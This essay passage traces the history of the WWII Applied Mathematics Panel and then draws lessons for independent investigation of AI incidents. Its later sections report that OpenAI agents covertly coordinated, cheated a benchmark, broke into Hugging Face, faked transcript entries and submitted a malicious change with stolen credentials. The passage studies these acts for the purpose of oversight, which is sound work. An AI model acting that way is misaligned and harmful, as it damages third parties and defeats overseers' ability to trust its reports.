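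In June 1945 the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published the theory as Wald's seventy-page *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The OSRD reissued the article under the old report number, and a government catalog entry for it is marked "No longer restricted". Columbia University Press published the applications as the Statistical Research Group's *Sequential analysis of statistical data* (1945), a revised edition in loose-leaf form, which would have let an inspection office replace individual sections.

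The release came while the country was still fighting Japan, probably because secrecy had stopped being useful. The method contained no information about any weapon, and it saved ammunition only if inspectors had it. A rule in use at thousands of plants would also have been hard to hide. The National Defense Research Committee said it published some of its declassified work, including the Panel's two statistical monographs, partly because the public would find it interesting.

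The work also got its first outside reviewers after its release. Tukey's (1947) *Statistical Research Group, Sequential Analysis of Statistical Data* reviewed the applications volume for the *Annals* nearly two years after the theory appeared there. Even Tukey was not a complete outsider, since he had spent the war in the fire control group at Princeton.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician, developed a sequential method for breaking German codes during the war, before Wald developed his. Terry Speed writes in a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics that the details stayed secret for decades. Turing's method used mathematics similar to Wald's, but publishing it would have revealed how the British had read enemy messages.

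### The papers in Wallis's box

Wald's eight memoranda on the vulnerability of bombers took much longer to reach the public. Some copies circulated, and analysts used the method in later wars, but nobody published the memoranda. The reason may have been neglect more than secrecy. The method applied to a narrow military problem, Wald died in 1950, and his colleagues had moved on to other work.

Wallis found the reports when he was clearing out papers he had kept since the group closed. He gave a large box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy. DePoy told Casselman that he read everything in the box, decided most of it was not worth preserving, and saved only a package of items by Wald. He published them, lightly edited, in July 1980.

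DePoy said that Wallis brought him the box after moving to Washington to become an under secretary of state, but Wallis took that post in 1982, two years after the memoranda came out. This error of memory matters little here, but much of the Panel's history rests on similar recollections. Wallis acknowledged the limits of his own memory when he explained that his 1950 letter on sequential analysis was valuable because he had written it thirty years closer to the events, with "a 37 year old's memory".

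The popular story about armor on the engines depends even more on memory. Apart from the note Wallis published in 1980, its main support is Stephen Stigler's recollection that Wallis and George Stigler had mentioned Wald's work in conversation. Stephen Stigler described the work in a 1989 letter to *Nature* about the fossil record, and Casselman thinks later versions of the story may have come from that letter. Websites that now tell the story show diagrams of damaged planes. One diagram is supposedly Wald's own, and several show the wrong kind of aircraft.

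One hint that the group did consider how officers might use the figures is a wartime note by Wallis, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*, which he mentions in his memoir. The note could show whether the group gave advice on armor. A copy may survive among the group's papers in the National Archives, where Casselman found the group's final report. For now, there is good evidence only that the method was used in later wars.

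### What counts as evidence of use

The Panel's final volumes contain many recommendations but few records of what clients did with them. Early in the war, for example, the Navy enclosed some of its submarine-detecting equipment in streamlined, liquid-filled shells called domes, which distorted the sound beam. The Panel's mathematicians recommended thin shells stiffened with ribs and suggested corrugating the inner walls to reduce reflections. Weaver, who reports these suggestions, does not say whether the Navy built domes that way. He does say that the gun predictor with wire wound on a sphere could not have reached useful accuracy without the Panel's calculation.

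The B-29 project shows that an answer could reach the right person and still have no visible effect. The researchers in Pasadena made films of how a formation's firepower changed as a fighter circled it. The president of the Army Air Forces Board thought they gave airmen the best idea of the subject yet presented. General LeMay and many gunnery officers watched several of the films in the Marianas. But the films were of little use for LeMay's night raids, because the bombers did not fly in formation.

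Continued funding is better evidence than praise, because an office that pays for more work presumably found the earlier work useful. Of the 48 projects that the services formally submitted, eight were continuing under other arrangements when the Panel closed. Seven of them were the Navy's, including the study of ship wakes. Princeton's tables of the effect of naval gunfire also continued under a Navy contract. The Army Air Forces continued the B-29 project at their proving ground under the name "Fire Power Analysis Project", which suggests that they kept the part they had always wanted.

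In their foreword to the final report, Bush and Conant wrote that the highest tribute to the mathematicians might be "the complete lack of astonishment which greeted their contributions". This kind remark describes the mathematicians' reputation rather than the effect of their work.

### Why nobody can measure the contribution

The Princeton group's estimate that its spacing rule raised the chance of hitting a ship by about 25 percent came from comparing two calculations. Nobody kept a comparison of results in combat, which would have required knowing how many crews used the rule and how they would have done without it.

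An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the old way of spacing bombs hits a ship in 40 percent of attacks, the new rule does so in 50 percent, and half of the crews adopt the rule. In 1,000 attacks, the crews can expect 450 hits instead of 400. If the enemy then switches to smaller ships, and the hit rate falls to 35 percent for the old method and about 44 percent for the new one, the same crews can expect about 394 hits. Total hits are now lower than before the rule was introduced, although the rule still raises the hit rate by about a quarter. To detect this benefit, a commander would have had to choose at random which crews used the rule and keep separate records for each group, and there is no sign that anyone did.

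Many studies also didn't end in a rule. The comparison of fighter guns, for example, mainly showed what to measure next. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes the general purpose of such models as making the grounds of a decision explicit. If officers then ordered a better test and chose a gun based on the results, the mathematicians had helped, but the records would show only an ordinary test and an officer's decision.

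The effect of sampling inspection comes closest to being measurable, because the number of items saved can be calculated. But the calculation does not show what the factory did with the time and ammunition it saved.

Most of the surviving judgments come from people who took part. Wallis called sequential analysis one of the most powerful statistical ideas of the previous third of a century. Rees remembered the Panel's successes with clients. Williams, who relies heavily on interviews with Rees, thinks Rees's position let her influence the Navy's ability to fight a modern war. The historian Larry Owens, whose work Kjeldsen draws on, pays more attention to what went wrong, especially Weaver's trouble with Wiener, von Neumann and Neyman.

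Wallis and Owens can both be right, because they were describing different people. The Panel could have used Wald very well and Wiener badly. It is hard to say which case was more typical, because historians have examined the famous people much more closely than the Panel's ordinary studies.

Some of the less flattering evidence also comes from insiders, such as Wilks on the bombing research and Weaver on the B-29 project. Neither had much to gain from admitting faults, so their admissions probably deserve more weight than the compliments.

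### After the Panel closed

Thornton Fry served as acting chief from 29 May 1945 until 5 April 1946, while the groups finished their work. Wilks wrote that the atomic bomb had already made much of the accuracy analysis for ordinary bombs, part of the Panel's largest statistical subject, obsolete, because a weapon with a very large radius of destruction does not need to land so precisely. He wanted the Army and Navy to set up a coordinated program for guided missiles and defenses against them, with analysts following each weapon from first design to testing.

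The sampling work had a more lasting influence. The Columbia group's research led to four books, all of which Wallis thought influential, Wald's *Sequential Analysis* (1947) by far the most. Wartime research in Britain also had a lasting influence. A group at the Ministry of Supply had to test a weapon with 22 components, and R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman devised an experiment that could estimate the separate effect of each component in a realistic number of trials. Plackett recalled more than forty years later that the results had been "somewhat difficult" to interpret. Speed suggests that the components probably affected one another, although the design assumed they did not. Industry now uses such designs widely, despite the disappointing first trial.

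Many of the Panel's people carried its work into new institutions. Rees became head of the mathematics branch of the Office of Naval Research, which the Navy set up in 1946 to fund university research. According to the American Philosophical Society's *American Mathematics Around World War II*, her example later informed the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency founded in 1950. She kept her wartime habit of engaging closely with the projects she was asked to fund, as her 1947 letters with the computer pioneer Herman Goldstine show. Richard Courant's department at New York University continued some of its Panel work, including the wake study, under a single Navy contract.

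The Navy continued to support statistics into the 1960s. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) applied sequential methods to a factory's continuous output instead of to separate batches. M. A. Girshick, who had contributed to one of the Columbia group's books, was by then at Stanford, working under an Office of Naval Research contract. *Statistical Control of a Bernoulli Process* (Taylor, 1965), another Stanford report on controlling production, had the same Navy task number, and by then the Army, the Air Force and NASA were sharing the cost.

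Friedman and Savage went to the University of Chicago, where Wallis founded a separate program in statistics in 1949. Neyman's laboratory at Berkeley became a separate department in 1955. J. D. Williams and Edwin Paxson went to RAND, where Williams led the mathematicians. The historian William Thomas finds archival evidence that RAND's planners meant its systems analysis to continue Weaver's approach, which used mathematics to work out the consequences of uncertain assumptions rather than to discover laws of war.

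Speed thinks many of the leading statisticians of the next forty years would never have entered the subject without the war. F. J. Anscombe, who had worked in the British group that tested the 22-component weapon, concluded from Wallis's memoir that statistics would be in better shape if the most promising new PhDs spent several years in a research team with a definite mission before, perhaps, returning to academic life.

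## What the model suggests for rapid-response AI safety research

Anscombe thought promising statisticians should spend several years in a research team with a definite mission. Several organizations that study advanced AI now have such a mission. Their most urgent questions concern AI agents, programs that use computers to carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent does something its developer did not intend, somebody has to find out quickly what happened and whether it could happen again. Weaver and his colleagues never faced a question like this, so any lesson drawn from their wartime work is an inference, and that work may be a poor guide.

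### Who investigates AI systems

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models can act on their own and how they behave when they do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests models by agreement with their developers and funds outside researchers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a division of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 under another name. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a draft bill would give it statutory authorization and funding, so for now its position depends heavily on the administration in office.

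University groups also do a good deal of AI safety research, but usually on grants for projects they proposed themselves, so an outsider with an urgent question has no claim on their time. Under the Panel's contracts, a professor agreed to provide mathematical services before anyone knew what the problems would be. Short contracts of this kind would suit universities now, because a group could take one on without giving up its other research.

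METR resembles one of the Panel's contract groups, except that no equivalent of the Panel oversees it. CAISI and the British institute are more like the services' own laboratories. No office seems to receive questions from all the AI companies and government agencies, compare them, and send each one to a team that is free.

### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer security problems. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By accident, some problems could not be solved as intended. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

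OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). When Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. They reached an agreement on 29 July, and the investigators began work at OpenAI's offices that evening. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working for METR under contract.

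The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Purpose | Agent transcripts available |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First investigation | About 285 |
| 5–6 August | Questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and more experiments | About 285 |
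| 15–16 August | Filling gaps in the data | About 1,300 |

A transcript contains one agent's actions and its written reasoning. The team also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied it several times. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyze the material.

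The report was published four weeks after the agreement. The Princeton group had taken two to five months to report on its heat-seeking devices, with far less material to read. METR's team had help from AI and had prepared its questions beforehand. In late July METR proposed that companies log incidents of this kind and that outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely resembled ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behavior.

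Early accounts of the attack held that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. But the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. A company that accepted the early account might have focused on hiding its answers better, which would have left this motive in place.

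### What the investigators could not settle

The OSRD's contracts left the method to the researchers. METR's agreement limited its work to seven questions. The excluded subjects included how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. But OpenAI had already disclosed that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and that agents continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigators examined neither activity. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had no mandate to confirm the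 report's claims.

About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down and encrypted. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not rerun the model on a version of the test without impossible problems to see whether it still cheated. For this model, METR had only the equivalent of combat records, without the controlled tests that Weaver had wanted for the B-29.

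#### Which records were missing

OpenAI collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. They were useful for learning what attackers did but would have overstated how common attacking was, because agents that used the message board without joining the attack were less likely to be included. Wald had the opposite problem, since he could see only the planes that came back. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board during the period, which removed most of the selection bias. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58 percent, joined the attack.

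To check how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100 and a true share of 90 percent, chance alone would often move the estimate by three percentage points and occasionally by six. The check also covered only messages on the main board, and the agents had some other ways of communicating.

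The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to alter them, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators also looked for subtler fakes and found none, but they could not rule them out. Wald's method does not deal with evidence that its subject has edited, because German gunners had no reason to alter the pattern of holes in American bombers.

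#### Who read the records

Three investigators had six days to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

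GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team saw no sign that its analysts were lying but was not confident it would have caught them. At Columbia, a statistician who doubted a table could have had somebody else recompute part of it by hand.

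### When the client is also the subject

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* praised the work but objected to the terms under which it was done. One said the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Another wrote that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could refuse METR access next time. A third replied that OpenAI had let the team come back twice when the first data was inadequate.

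OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and conditions of its work in general terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, while METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred. METR could state at the front of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and METR stated that OpenAI had not.

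The critics have a point, which METR partly concedes. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them, but the footnote shows that they were under a pressure that Wallis's group at Columbia hardly felt. The Navy could have ignored Wald's sampling method if it disliked it, but it could not easily have kept him from working on the Army's problems.

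The Navy also had little reason to want a false answer about its own shells, because it was going to fire them at an enemy and a flattering report would have lost it battles. An AI company has some of the same interest, because it may suffer another escape if it doesn't understand why its agents escaped. But a full account could also bring lawsuits, regulation and the loss of trade secrets. OpenAI was the client, owned the evidence, and was the subject of the investigation.

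Military clients could be selective too. The Army Air Forces supported the B-29 flights but took no interest in the studies meant to connect those flights with the rest of the project. OpenAI likewise asked for an inquiry into the benchmark but not into its own safeguards. However, OpenAI was limiting scrutiny of its own conduct, whereas the Army Air Forces were ignoring advice on how to use a bomber.

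OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of agents in training and strengthened their isolation. METR was not allowed to assess these remedies, so outsiders cannot tell from its report whether they are enough.

A government could be the client instead, and the American government already has some ability to act. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of new models under unspecified criteria. The Panel's practice could help most here, because a research team that doesn't know the criteria can spend weeks measuring something that makes no difference to the decision. Rees and the other technical aides would have asked officials which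 facts about a model would change their decision, and only then looked for somebody to establish them.

### Which questions to take

A research team will miss incidents if it waits to be asked, and so will a company that waits to be caught. The Panel learned of Edwin Paxson's neglected gunsight only when he scolded Weaver for it, even though no one at Eglin Field had a motive to hide the problem. Companies sometimes do have a motive to hide incidents. METR's proposed log would help if someone outside the company could read all of it. A triage desk could then select cases that companies would not have referred themselves.

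An AI triage desk could use much the same test as the Panel's executive committee, which asked whether its people could do something useful in the time available with data they could get. The desk would need at least one other test, because a case may matter most when the company refuses to supply the data. The committee shared members with the contract groups, which saved time during the war, but sharing members with AI companies would undermine the desk's purpose.

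According to Gross and Sampat, military liaison officers changed often, and the OSRD partly made up for this by having contacts at several levels of the services. An AI investigator who depends on one friendly person at a company is also vulnerable to turnover.

### Teams that are free when the question arrives

The Panel's groups already had contracts, clearances and staff when a question arrived. METR's team moved almost as fast in July because it already existed and had funding that did not come from OpenAI. But it negotiated the scope, access and redactions after the incident, with a company that by then knew what it might want to leave out. The parties could settle most of these terms before an incident, when neither side knows which one they will apply to.

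Funding a team in advance also means paying for some idle time. Suppose that a single team needs four weeks for each investigation and that requests arrive at random. If the team takes them in order and is busy for a share *u* of its time, a standard result from the mathematics of queues gives the average wait before it can start:

average wait = 4 × *u* / (2 × (1 − *u*)) weeks

| Share of time the team is busy | Investigations per year | Average wait |
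|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 or 7 | 2 weeks |
| 80% | 10 | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 12 | 18 weeks |

A funder who wanted good value might aim for the last row. That would yield five more investigations a year than the first row, but the response would no longer be rapid. Real waits would probably be longer, because a weakness shared by several companies could cause several incidents at once. A triage desk can move urgent cases to the front, but then the others wait even longer.

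The Columbia group used its slack time to produce general statistical tables. An AI team could use quiet weeks to build tools for reading transcripts and to measure how often its AI analysts make mistakes. METR's investigators were still adjusting their instructions to their AI analysts during the investigation. If they had measured the error rate beforehand, they could have told readers how much to trust the parts of the analysis they had not checked.

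In a June commentary on OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote that outside audits and tests for severe risks would rely on methods that do not yet exist. According to Gross and Sampat, James Conant thought the time for basic research was before a crisis, and during the war the NDRC mostly had to use what scientists already knew. The Panel could draw on centuries of probability theory, but the study of why AI agents misbehave is only a few years old, so a rapid-response unit for AI would run out of existing results to apply sooner than the Panel did.

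Companies are nevertheless about to hire auditors. In September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a commitment with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the administration's task force and the companies set a 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors, under a nonbinding agreement (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Dates for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

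An auditor hired by the company it audits is working for that company. The NDRC paid for the Panel's work with federal money, and the office that wanted the answer was not a party to the contract. This rule could easily be copied. For example, companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent office could choose the auditor and approve the bill.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Three members of Congress have proposed something closer to the Navy's antisubmarine group, whose analysts worked at headquarters with the operational records. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading developers, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy,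 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the draft with two rival bills.

| Bill | Who would test the models | How the government could stop a model |
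|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary could block its release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | It would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | A new regulator could block it, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test of these designs. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. Even a test before internal use might have come too late, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing the model. Evaluators who worked at the company every day might at least have seen the early warnings that OpenAI later said could have prompted a faster response.

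Evaluators on site could also notice problems that nobody had thought to refer to them, as Paxson did at the proving ground. But the wartime record suggests that working on site could also limit their independence. The Navy's analysts got their records but lost control over who could read many of their reports. Government evaluators in a company would be in much the same position as the analysts whom the OSRD later employed and lent to commanders. To stay independent, they would need a way to send findings out without the company's consent. They would probably also need to rotate back to their own office regularly, as the Navy's group did.

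The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. The Panel accepted well over a hundred studies in its first 18 months. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so the bill's timetable could change.

Until such a law passes, access depends on developers' consent. OpenAI notes in its proposal for federal regulation that developers have partnered with CAISI on tests before release. It adds that the government has things no company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defense against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A nonprofit like METR generally lacks these. CAISI is therefore better placed to ask whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while METR was well placed to ask why OpenAI's agents had cheated. The Panel's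 staff were cleared to see both their client's secrets and their allies' reports, and no present-day body seems to have both kinds of access routinely.

### What a company's staff can tell investigators

Evaluators and visiting investigators rely on what a company's staff tell them. METR praised the nine researchers it interviewed for being forthcoming during a busy period. But staff have to follow their employer's rules on sensitive information, and an employee who is unsure what those rules permit will say less.

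The Panel's researchers worked under strict secrecy too, but everybody knew that the technical aides carried information between them and the client. A company and its outside investigators could name similar go-betweens in advance and write down what they may discuss. The two sides could also agree that any dispute over a disclosure goes to somebody outside the company before anyone loses a job.

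### When the wartime model transfers

Gross and Sampat think the OSRD's approach is most relevant to acute crises, which they distinguish mainly by their urgency, since losses can spiral if nobody contains the problem quickly. They also stress that the war produced many different problems at once. In their modern example, COVID-19, the American government concentrated on vaccines. The vaccine program succeeded, but they argue that a single organization managing research on a broader range of problems might have done better. They add that people who look to the war for a model usually choose the Manhattan Project, which had one goal, although the OSRD is sometimes the better comparison.

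AI incidents fit this description fairly well. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face over a few days, and OpenAI found out a week later. The questions that followed concerned computer security, model training, test design and a company's conduct, and no single laboratory is expert in all of these. This favors an office like the Panel's, which had no laboratory and focused on finding the right people.

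Other conditions have changed. Bush had direct access to the President and an effectively unrestricted budget. By October 1941 the OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists, many of whom had friends or relatives in danger. Today's politics are more divided, as Gross and Sampat note, and the research system is far more developed than it was in 1940. They suggest the response to COVID-19 may have been scattered simply because the ability to do the work was spread across many places.

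The NDRC preferred contractors that would need the least new staff and equipment, because speed mattered more than cost. Under that rule, radar went to MIT and mathematics to Columbia and Princeton. In AI, much of the existing staff and equipment is in the companies, so an office that followed the rule today would often give the work to the company under investigation or to one of its competitors. To avoid this, a rapid-response unit would have to accept slower and more expensive work at first, while it built up its own computing and staff.

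It would also need access that a company cannot withdraw. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. One of the LessWrong commenters wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates airplane crashes. The board can demand evidence by law. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise, but the board writes the findings itself. Investigators with that power would have less reason to worry, as METR did, that they might not be invited back after a harsh report.

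Staff who are compelled to answer questions may volunteer nothing more. The OSRD could not compel officers to cooperate, and Bush thought its best programs grew out of civilians and officers meeting over a problem that the officers knew firsthand. METR's second and third visits happened because OpenAI wanted a better answer. The investigators had said in their private drafts what information was missing from the data, much as the Columbia group had said what test would settle the choice of fighter guns, and OpenAI supplied that information within days. A legal right to evidence would be most useful when a company does not respond this way.

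Rapid-response researchers could cheaply adopt the NDRC's wartime habit of paying for several competing approaches at once when a problem was very uncertain. After a serious incident, two teams could study the same transcripts separately, using AI analysts from different developers, and compare their conclusions before publishing. If they disagreed about the agents' motives, readers would learn how much the findings depended on which model read the transcripts. At the prices METR gives, computing for a second team would have cost about $400,000 more.
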